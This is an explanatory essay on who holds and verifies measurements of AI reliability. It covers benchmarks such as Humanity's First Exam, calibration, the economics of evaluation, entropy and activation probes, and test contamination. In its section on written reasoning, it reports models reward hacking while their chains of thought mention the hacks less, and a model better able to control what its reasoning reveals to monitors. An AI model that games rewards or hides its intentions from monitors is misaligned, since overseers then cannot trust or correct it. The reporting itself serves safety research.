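# The Epistemic Commons and AI: Who Should Hold and Verify Measurements of Model Reliability

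## What is a measurement of AI reliability, and what could be shared about it?

The reliability of an AI model is how consistently it gives correct or intended results across repeated tries, reworded requests and real conditions of use. Most AI models in everyday use are large language models, which build an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A small change of wording can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A measurement of reliability expresses this consistency as a number. The number comes from an evaluation, which is any structured test of a model's abilities, errors or behaviour. The evaluation is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models.

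Few users can make such measurements themselves. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from an old observation in philosophy that nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. People now depend on AI systems for knowledge in a similar way, and they also depend on others for knowledge about those systems. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose sees one answer. To find out how often such answers are wrong, they would have to ask many questions, repeat each one many times, and have somebody competent mark the results. Most people therefore rely on tests run by somebody else, often the company that sells the model.

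An epistemic commons is knowledge that a community relies on and maintains under shared rules. Whether knowledge of AI reliability could be such a commons depends first on what that knowledge consists of.

### Ability and reliability

Most benchmarks measure ability, meaning whether a model can do a task at all. Researchers usually report pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right on a single try, or pass@k, the share it gets right on at least one of k tries. A stricter score, passᵏ, is the share it gets right on all k tries. Pass@k and passᵏ can differ widely. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while its pass⁴ is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

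*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict kind of score to easy questions, in a benchmark that Google researchers released on November 24, 2026. The researchers started from social media posts showing off elementary mistakes by leading models, sorted such mistakes into 23 narrow skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if it tested a single skill, a person without special knowledge could solve it, a failure would look absurd, and at least one of a panel of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each family built around one qualifying question. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

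Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their strict scores, which require a model to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had lenient family scores between 98.5% and 100%, but their strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who saw only the lenient scores could not tell the most consistent model from one that fails about four families in five on the strict measure.

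A small error rate compounds over repeated answers. If a model errs on 3% of its answers, and the errors are independent, its chance of giving five right answers in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Its chance of giving 23 in a row is below one half. This calculation is only an illustration. Kelly and colleagues scored repeated tries and variants directly, and the 86% is close to their 85.8% by coincidence. Real errors need not be independent. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and never failed any other, it would score 97% both on a single try and on five tries in a row. The drop between the two kinds of score therefore reflects errors that occur on some tries but not others.

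That matters most where a model works through many steps without supervision. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with a single-try score of 96% to 98% can still fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. This is true only to the extent that one wrong step ruins the whole task. A system that catches and corrects its own errors will do better than multiplying its per-step success rates would suggest. The exam provides little evidence about this ability, since Kelly and colleagues limited it to single questions without outside tools.

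The 85.8% is also not an estimate of how often leading models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers kept only seed questions that some model had already failed. The exam therefore contains far more traps than everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that uses a model only for text could see quite different results. Scores also change with how much computing a model uses for each answer, as Rojas noted in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026). Although Google wrote the test, the same article reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. A reliability figure means little without the version of the model, its settings, the kind of questions, the number of repeats and the marking rule.

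### Calibration

An unreliable model does less damage if its users can tell when to doubt it. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and gets 70 right. A well-calibrated model would have got about 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

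ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ the number in group m, accₘ the share of right answers in that group and confₘ the group's average confidence. If the model in the example also gave 100 answers at 60% confidence and got 60 of them right, its ECE would be ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0, or 0.10, where 0 is a perfect score.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) documents an early case of bad calibration. The test consists of expert-level questions, 3,000 of them in more than 100 fields according to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. The models of early 2025 answered fewer than 10% correctly. They also expressed high certainty in their answers while being wrong more than 80% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the case shows why accuracy and calibration need separate figures. A low score on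 very hard questions is forgivable, but high confidence in wrong answers is a separate fault, and users who cannot check the answers have no protection against it.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero. The result also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. The evaluator gets the confidence either from the model's own statements or from internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word, which many developers do not show to outsiders.

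### Private goods, public goods and commons

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether an owner can keep others out. A private good has both properties. For example, when a doctor spends an hour marking a model's medical answers, nobody else can use that hour, and the doctor can refuse to sell it. A public good, such as street lighting, has neither property, because one passer-by does not use up the light and nobody can easily stop another from walking under it. With a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, use leaves less for others but it is difficult to keep people out. A subscription newsletter is often called a club good because the publisher can lock out non-payers, but an extra reader leaves no less for the rest.

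A commons here means a shared resource together with a community and its rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces the distinction between a commons and a shared resource without rules to a dispute between the ecologist Garrett Hardin and the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In 1968 Hardin described a pasture open to all, where each herder gains the full benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herders together ruin the grass. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. Many real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems belong to communities that limit use and organise upkeep, some for centuries. Ostrom drew eight design principles for governing a commons from these cases.

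Garrido-Merchán applies this theory to knowledge by drawing on later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess. In their account, knowledge is not used up when people learn it, but the labour and equipment that store it, check it and keep it current are limited. Anyone can copy a benchmark for free, for example, but it decays without maintenance.

Measurements of AI reliability contain both kinds of thing. A published score, such as a model's 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, is a public good. Any number of people can read it without reducing its value to others, and once it is out, nobody can practically restrict it to those who paid for the test. Its value does fade as developers replace their models, regardless of how many people have read it.

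A test question differs because publishing it can make it useless for testing. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if a question and its answer appear there, a later model may have been trained on both, and a correct response may reflect memory rather than skill. Specialists call this contamination, and it spoils the question for every evaluator, including those who had no part in publishing it. With this in mind, Google's researchers published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private, according to Rojas. Outsiders can judge whether the published questions are fair, but they have to trust Google about the rest.

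The exam will grow easier as models improve, so Google opened a three-week public contest for new everyday questions that leading models still get wrong, with $50,000 in merchandise as prizes. Contestants supply what commons theorists call provision, the labour that keeps a shared resource from running down. It is doubtful that the result counts as a commons, because Garrido-Merchán's definition requires a defined community to decide together on access, contribution and benefit. The public contributes questions, but one company controls the benchmark.

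### Does the market produce enough of this knowledge?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that markets will supply too little of the knowledge people need to verify AI. In their account, the cost of having a machine do a task falls fast as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because checking takes human experts' time and often a long wait for outcomes. A firm that deploys an AI system without checking it collects the savings at once, while the harm may come later and fall partly on other people. Checking also produces findings that would help many others who have not paid for them, and economists expect markets to supply too little of any good whose benefits spill over in this way.

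Suppose a thorough test of a medical model costs $1 million, and the results would be worth $50,000 to each of 100 hospitals, or $5 million in total. No single hospital has a reason to pay for the test alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay and publish the results. A company could run the test and sell the results for $20,000 a copy. That would cover the cost, but only as long as the company kept the results from anyone who had not paid. A clinic that could not afford $20,000 would go without the results, even though giving it a copy would cost nothing.

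Catalini and colleagues add a reason why such knowledge tends to collect in few hands. In their model of online platforms, the cost of checking a transaction is

c = w × (t / S) × 1 / χ(K)

where w is the wage of the human checker, S the checker's expertise, t the wait before the outcome is known, and K the platform's own record of past frauds, disputes and failures. The function χ rises with K. The platform with the longest record can thus check most cheaply, which brings it more business and an even longer record, while a newcomer pays full price. They expect the same of libraries of rare AI failures, which in private hands would become "a proprietary moat rather than a shared utility". Each firm would then go on to repeat mistakes that another had already found. Their remedy is public spending on certified datasets, registries of outcomes, standard tools for evaluation and open formats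 for audits.

One objection is that firms already earn substantial revenue by selling measurements of AI models. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public leaderboard. Under its earlier name, LMArena, the company added a paid service for enterprises, developers and AI laboratories. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) and Arena's own *$100M in eight months* both report that the service reached $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months. This revenue depends on how much customers use the service, so it is less secure than subscription income. Another benchmarking company, Artificial Analysis, offers a seat at $417 a month on its pricing page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. Its policy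 is that model providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing.

The sales show that some customers will pay for evaluation. They are weaker evidence against what economists call underprovision, where the market supplies less than would be worth supplying, because revenue shows only what the market supplies. The sales are also for a particular kind of product. Arena's votes record which answer people prefer, and a preferred answer may be wrong, or right only on that occasion.

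The paid products fit the theory rather well. Subscribers to Artificial Analysis can export data, build on the company's API and read its industry reports, and large clients can commission their own benchmarks. Arena's paying customers receive detailed analytics and samples of the underlying feedback, which they can use to verify the numbers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Both companies give away the headline ranking, which is a public good, and make their money from a club good that includes the detail that would help someone check the ranking or apply it to a particular job. Catalini and colleagues in effect foresee this business, since in the same paper they advise investors to buy incident libraries and outcome registries because competitors would find them hard to copy.

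Free evaluation exists beyond the leaderboards, but much of it is funded by people other than its readers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks, relies mainly on donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Google paid for Humanity's First Exam and sells some of the models that the exam tests. Donors and interested companies evidently choose which part of the gap predicted by the theory to fill.

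Catalini and colleagues' argument for public funding is therefore strongest for records of failure and weakest for rankings, which attract an audience and so can make money. A catalogue of the unusual conditions in which a model fails is useful to many firms but costly to compile, so a firm that has one gains by keeping it private. Even for these records, they reason from incentives and do not count what is missing. A direct test would show how often one company's customers run into failures that another company had already recorded, but nobody can run it while the records stay private.

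### Four things to hold

Different parties can hold different pieces of a measurement, which is easy to miss when discussing who "owns" it. Custody here means control over who may see, use, change or publish a piece. The following division into four pieces is a working one and is not based on an established scheme, but it fits the cases above. The last column applies it to Humanity's First Exam.

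| Piece | What it includes | Who holds it in Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Test materials | Questions, reference answers and the rules for marking | Google keeps 432 questions private; anyone may use the other 112 |
| Access to the model | Permission and means to run it, at known settings, and sometimes to look inside it | Each developer, for its own models |
| Records of results | Every answer, with its mark, the model version, the settings and the date | Google's researchers, who published scores computed from them |
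| Verdicts | The conclusion: a ranking, a pass or fail, a judgement that the model is fit for some use | Google for the ranking; each buyer for the question of whether 92.4% is good enough |

Other evaluators combine these pieces differently. At Arena, members of the public write the test questions, developers provide access to the models, and Arena keeps the records and sells analysis of them. The ranking is open to all. Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy instead divides the field into data, computing power, models, energy, and a layer of "knowledge and evaluation" that includes both benchmarks and leaderboards. Grouping these together suits a survey of the whole industry, but it blurs the difference between test questions that must be kept secret and scores that should be public.

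Access, verdicts and records also differ as economic goods. Access is close to a private good because each test run takes computing time and the developer can refuse access. A published verdict is a public good, but the authority to issue one is scarce, because a buyer facing ten contradictory verdicts is not much better off than a buyer with none. Records are easy to copy, and outsiders need them to check whether a score is right. But a full record contains the questions as well as the answers, so publishing the record of a secret test also makes its questions public.

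## What do a model's internal signals reveal, and who can see them?

While computing an answer, a model produces numbers that bear on whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Someone who can read these internal signals can sometimes pick out a doubtful answer without knowing the subject. The signals include the probability of each word and the activations, which are the intermediate values inside the model. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this too, although it is text and not a by-product of the computation.

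### Token probabilities and entropy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token in five steps:

1. Software splits the text so far into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers, or vector.
2. The model passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and produces new vectors, which are the activations (also known as hidden states).
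3. From the last vector the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
4. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then starts again.

If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

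Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2.89, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 18, 1 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Programmers usually work with the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities or "logprobs". Here they are −0.105 for the likely token and −3.00 for each of the others.

Entropy condenses the whole set of probabilities into one number:

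H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Three equally likely tokens would give ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, and a token with probability 1 would give zero. An evaluator can compute the entropy at every token of an answer and take the average or the maximum.

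Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across possible next tokens, which is different from its uncertainty about a fact. A model that would always name Paris as the capital of France may still have several likely ways to begin the sentence, which raises the entropy. Entropy can also be very low when a model repeats a widespread error.

### Measuring whether a signal works

The usual score for a warning signal is the AUC, short for "area under the ROC curve" (some papers write AUROC). The curve shows how many wrong answers a signal catches, and how many right ones it flags by mistake, at each alarm threshold. If an evaluator draws one right and one wrong answer at random, the AUC of a confidence signal is the chance that the right answer has the higher confidence. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

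Suppose a model gives two right answers with 90% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones with 70% and 30%. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75. Unlike calibration, AUC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. The model with an ECE of zero that gave every answer 70% confidence would have an AUC of only 0.5, because it ranks no answer above another.

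### Stated confidence against entropy

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, used this measure to compare models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. They tested four small open models, OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their 200 questions included 80 about common facts and 20 about facts that sound implausible, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. The other 100 had no correct answer, so the right response was to decline. There were 25 each about invented people and papers, invented historical events, invented citations, and things nobody could know, such as the contents of the next room.

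When Mason and Anand asked the models how confident they were, the AUC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. Values below 0.5 mean that the models tended to express more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Confidence was highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Mason and Anand attribute this to the training objective, which favours fluent text. A model may state an obscure true detail less fluently than an invented account.

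They give few details of how they collected and scored these statements. A reliably backwards signal is still informative, because someone who trusted the models less the more confident they sounded would get an AUC of 1 minus the original figure, or 0.64 to 0.72, from text alone. This would work only where the inversion holds, and half the questions in this experiment were traps.

Average entropy reached an AUC of 0.757 across the four models. According to the appendix, this measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, which is slightly different from separating right from wrong answers. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Fabricated answers have high entropy according to one chart's caption, but lower entropy than answers to knowable questions according to another's. Anyone building a warning system would first have to check the direction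 on their own data. Five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.88, although Mason and Anand had data on only the five most likely tokens at each step for these models.

They then asked how much entropy would help someone who can check only some of a model's answers. Without any checks, 75.8% of the answers were right. The table shows how accuracy rose when a checker examined 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers and corrected the errors. The row for random choice is calculated from the 75.8% figure, and the other rows are Mason and Anand's results.

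| Rule for choosing answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Length of the answer | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, plus a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Entropy beat the text-only rule by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. A checker with a 10% budget examines 80 of 800 answers. Choosing those 80 by entropy found about 47 errors, compared with about 27 when choosing by length and 19 when choosing at random. Using entropy added only about 2.4% to the cost of running the models.

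The comparison somewhat disadvantages text-only methods, however. Mason and Anand balanced their test set so that right and wrong answers within each category had similar lengths. This was meant to stop a checker from exploiting length, but their text-only rule relied on length. They also did not test semantic entropy, a stronger text-only method that they discuss in their review of earlier work. This method involves asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning, and treating disagreement between the groups as a warning that an answer may be wrong. It requires several runs per question but no access to the model's internals. The experiment therefore supports the entropy measure they tested as a signal that takes little compute, but leaves open how much better that measure is than the best text-only method available to an outsider.

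### Two impossibility theorems

Mason and Anand go further and argue that no amount of training can make text alone sufficient. Their argument rests on two theorems, which they illustrate with the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists, and declines to answer if neither the researcher nor the study exists.

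The representational theorem concerns a model that sees only the question. Mason and Anand count a model as honest, with margin ε, if it gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when there is one, and declines with probability at least 1 − ε when there is none. Since the question is the same in both worlds, so are the model's probabilities. To be honest in both worlds it would need

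P(correct answer) + P(declining) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

If ε is 0.1, the probabilities of the two responses would have to add up to at least 1.8. The probabilities of two different responses to the same question cannot add up to more than 1, so no such model exists for any ε below 0.5.

The arithmetic is correct, but the proof holds the model fixed while the world changes. Real models learn from text about the world. If Yamamoto's study existed and hundreds of papers discussed it, training in world A would produce a different model from training in world B, and each could respond correctly in its own world. The theorem therefore covers only facts the model did not learn in training, such as private matters, events after the training data ends, and papers too obscure to have affected the model.

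This theorem still applies when internal signals are exported. A model with the same weights and the same question computes the same probabilities in both worlds, so its entropy is the same too. Outside evidence, such as a search of a journal database, avoids the theorem's limit, and Mason and Anand include such evidence among their design principles. Entropy can help only with the related task of showing that the model has no firm answer about Yamamoto.

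The learnability theorem concerns whether a model that can consult documents could learn to use them honestly. A supervisor rewards the model's answers during training but has limited resources for checking each one. Suppose the limit is ten minutes, and finding out whether Yamamoto's study is real takes an hour. The supervisor cannot finish the check, so it sees the same plausible answer in both worlds and has to give the same reward. Equal rewards push the model in the same direction on average, so it cannot learn to answer in world A and decline in world B. Mason and Anand add that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to none, which makes the model more likely to invent one.

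This result depends on the limit on checking time. A supervisor who spent the full hour on one answer in a hundred, chosen at random, would reward the model differently in the two worlds on average, and the proof would no longer apply. A supervisor could also reward the model for declining whenever an answer would take too long to check. That would stop the invention in world B, but the model would also decline in world A, where it could have helped. Training also includes many questions whose answers are quick to check, and the model could learn from these to follow the documents on the slower ones too. Mason and Anand limit the claim to checking in deployment, because people who prepare training data can spend much longer on each example.

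They used the proof checker Lean to verify the theorems as stated. For the learnability theorem, Lean checked that the training updates are equal, but the step from there to "no learning algorithm can converge" is informal. The claim that the definitions describe real language models is also informal, as they acknowledge.

A related lemma shows that if each judge in a chain sees only what the previous one passed on, later judges cannot recover information that the first did not have. This is a reason for caution when using one AI model to grade another's text, but the lemma does not apply to a judge who looks the matter up, as a librarian would by searching for Yamamoto's paper.

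### Where entropy fails

The clearest failure that Mason and Anand report involves citations. Fabricated citations had lower entropy than real ones, because a model can produce a made-up reference in a familiar format with little uncertainty, whereas the details of a real one are harder to reproduce. Mason and Anand addressed this with the citation lookup in the last row of the table. The result also weakens their case that a model cannot be both confident in its probabilities and wrong. They argue that training ties confidence to correctness, because the model computes its confidence and its choice of token together. But training only encourages probabilities that match the model's training text, and a false citation can closely resemble that text.

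A model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, just as it does a well-known fact. As models get better at declining, entropy becomes less useful for telling honest answers from dishonest ones. Entropy thresholds also need resetting for each field, since unanswerable questions rarely make up half of a real workload.

Deliberate training could do more damage. A developer might reward a model for producing confident probabilities when it invents content, and Mason and Anand leave open whether this could break the link between entropy and correctness. They expect each new attack to need a new defence. They did not test closed models that hide log-probabilities, so all their evidence for entropy comes from models that expose them.

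### Probes that predict errors

Token probabilities come from the last step of a model's computation. The activations of earlier layers contain much more information. Researchers extract some of it with probes, which are small classifiers that they train on the activations without changing the model.

*LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical recipe. For each question, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer, feed the question and each answer through the model, and record the activations at the last token in every layer. They then train a logistic regression for each layer to predict which answers are correct. If h is the vector of activations, the probe computes

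P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where the weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples. The layer with the best AUC on a separate set of questions supplies the final probe, which the researchers apply to new questions.

Results depend heavily on the task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B classified simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The statements were unambiguous, and the model was reading them, not writing them. For answers to questions, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.693 for a method calibrated on only 50 examples, well above the result for log-probabilities in the same test. At that AUC, the method ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about three pairs out of ten.

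Some probes work before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations right after the question and predicted whether the answer would be correct. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, and predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence or methods without access to the internals. A service could use such a probe to send questions the model would probably get wrong to a stronger model or a person. Correctness was harder to predict in mathematics. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) probes during the reasoning instead, citing the difficulty of reading confidence from the activations before a mathematical answer.

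Long reasoning also makes the signal harder to find. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, where a linear probe predicted success with an AUC of only 0.64. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, reached 0.76 on the same task, so the information was evidently still present but in a less linear form. However, when the probes had to predict the success rate rather than just success or failure, both did worse, and the flexible probe deteriorated more than the linear one.

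A probe that finds the right answer in a model's activations does not show that the model deliberately hid it. *Temporal Predictors* also describes earlier work in which models ranked a correct fact highest internally but repeatedly failed to produce it. The probe is equally useful to a user in either case, because it gives a warning that the text does not. But outsiders can build a probe only if they can read the activations and have enough marked answers to train and test it. The published results mentioned above come from open models, so they are weak evidence of how well probes would work on the closed models that most people use.

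### Written reasoning

Models that reason before answering produce a chain of thought, a text in which they work through the problem. A person can read this text, unlike a vector of activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring it for misbehaviour could be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs. In the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that the method may be fragile under different training procedures, new data sources or further increases in scale.

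Google found that training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, solutions that score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

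By a rough calculation, a monitor that reads only the reasoning would show a modest improvement while hacking got worse. If the 26% rise is a rise in the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would grow from about 11 to 46.

The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to production models. In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

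Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of its training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, earlier error affected far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes. Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The sample would therefore almost certainly include a faulty episode, though the inspector would still have to know what to look for.

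It is not clear how much harm these errors did. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but mainly for reasons other than the errors, such as habits that spread from the training of their visible answers. Redwood also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its risk report. Outsiders know about the errors because Anthropic disclosed them. Someone who has only the text of a model's reasoning cannot tell whether training has taught the model to leave things out, so they also need to know how the model was trained to use that text as a signal.

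Newer models may make monitoring written reasoning less reliable even without such accidents. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". It also describes OpenAI's Astra as much better than before at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes there. Tests for this kind of control are recent. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a strong version of the ability, which went unnoticed at release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

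### What providers export

Anyone with enough computing power can read all the signals of an open model, since its weights are public. Users of a closed model can read only the signals that come through its API, the interface their software uses to send questions and receive answers. Mason and Anand describe a move towards secrecy. Early APIs such as GPT-3's returned log-probabilities, but leading models, especially reasoning models, now typically return only text.

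In July 2025 Google added log-probabilities to the Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, promoted them as a way to build more reliable applications. Later models appear to have lost the feature. A developer posting as J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, could get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. According to the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned them until one day they began to give an error. Another developer noticed, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer Interactions API lacks the log-probability settings.

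In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although one of them did get some from GPT-5.1. The term "reasoning models" is imprecise here, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as that model's default level of reasoning. All of these posts are users' reports about the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generations. They show that a provider can withdraw a signal after customers have built software around it, but they are not evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude return in December 2026.

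Mason and Anand set out three options for providers:

| What the provider exports | What users receive | Who can verify, according to Mason and Anand |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | Text with token probabilities, entropy and related data | Users and outside auditors, independently of the provider |
| A summary | Text with a warning, such as "this output is risky" | Users have some guidance, but auditors cannot verify independently |
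| Text only | The answer | The provider alone |

The last column understates what text can reveal. Humanity's First Exam measured the consistency of 18 models from their answers, and anyone with an API account and an answer key can do something similar. Users who see only text lose a warning that takes little compute and applies to a particular answer, even if nobody has marked that question before. Outsiders can also partly test a summary by collecting the warnings for a thousand answers, having experts mark the answers, and computing the AUC of the warnings. They could not find out how the provider produced the warnings, or whether it would keep producing them the same way.

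Even a full export requires some trust in the provider, because its software produces the numbers. Proving that they came from the model in question would take secure computation.

### Reasons for withholding signals

The most obvious commercial reason for providers to withhold log-probabilities is to prevent copying, although the error messages give no reason and Mason and Anand do not examine the motives. A competitor can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a practice called distillation, and probabilities are better training data for this than text. In the earlier example, the text shows only the likely token that the model picked, while the probabilities also show how likely the two alternatives were. Written reasoning is also useful for distillation because it shows the intermediate steps, and releasing the probabilities of every reasoning token would in effect reveal that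 reasoning.

Hiding these signals only slows a copier down, since the answers can still serve as training data. The risk of copying also varies by signal. A copier cannot tell from an entropy of 0.39 nats what the three tokens were or which was most probable, so a provider could export one entropy value per token and reveal much less than with full log-probabilities. Mason and Anand's entropy rule needed only those values. For activations and raw reasoning, where the risk is greater, a provider could give access only to auditors bound by confidentiality.

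Providers might also worry that customers would misread the numbers. A user could easily take a token probability of 0.99 to mean a 99% chance that a statement is true, and the results on citations show how wrong that reading can be. Publishing the signal's AUC for different kinds of questions would reduce this risk, though someone would have to measure it again for each new model.

Wide use of a signal could also make it less reliable. If buyers preferred models with low entropy, developers would have a reason to train for low entropy whether or not the answers improved. Similarly, the penalty in Google's run reduced talk of shortcuts without reducing the shortcuts. Keeping the signal secret would not remove this risk, because a developer can train against a signal that only it can see. Outsiders could detect the loss of reliability by comparing entropy with graded answers across versions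 of a model, but only if the provider kept exporting the entropy values.

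## Who should keep the test questions?

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets anyone check them for mistakes but risks contaminating later models' training data. Keeping them secret keeps the test useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust that the questions are fair and the reference answers correct. Google published about a fifth of the questions in Humanity's First Exam and kept the rest secret.

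### How questions leak

Test questions reach a model's training data by four main routes, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). Developers may collect a benchmark's files when they gather text from the internet. They may also pick up its questions from blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions. The questions and answers they later use to teach a model to follow instructions may resemble the benchmark's. Finally, some developers deliberately add test questions to raise a score.

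Anyone who has the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders rarely have it, so they look for traces in the model's behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to do this. A benchmark's makers can put a unique code, called a canary string, among the questions and later check whether a model can reproduce it. Evaluators can reword the questions and see whether the score drops, or compare scores on questions from before and after the training data's cutoff date. Statistical tests can also estimate whether a model has seen a particular text, but many need token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method reliable for all kinds of contamination, access and training.

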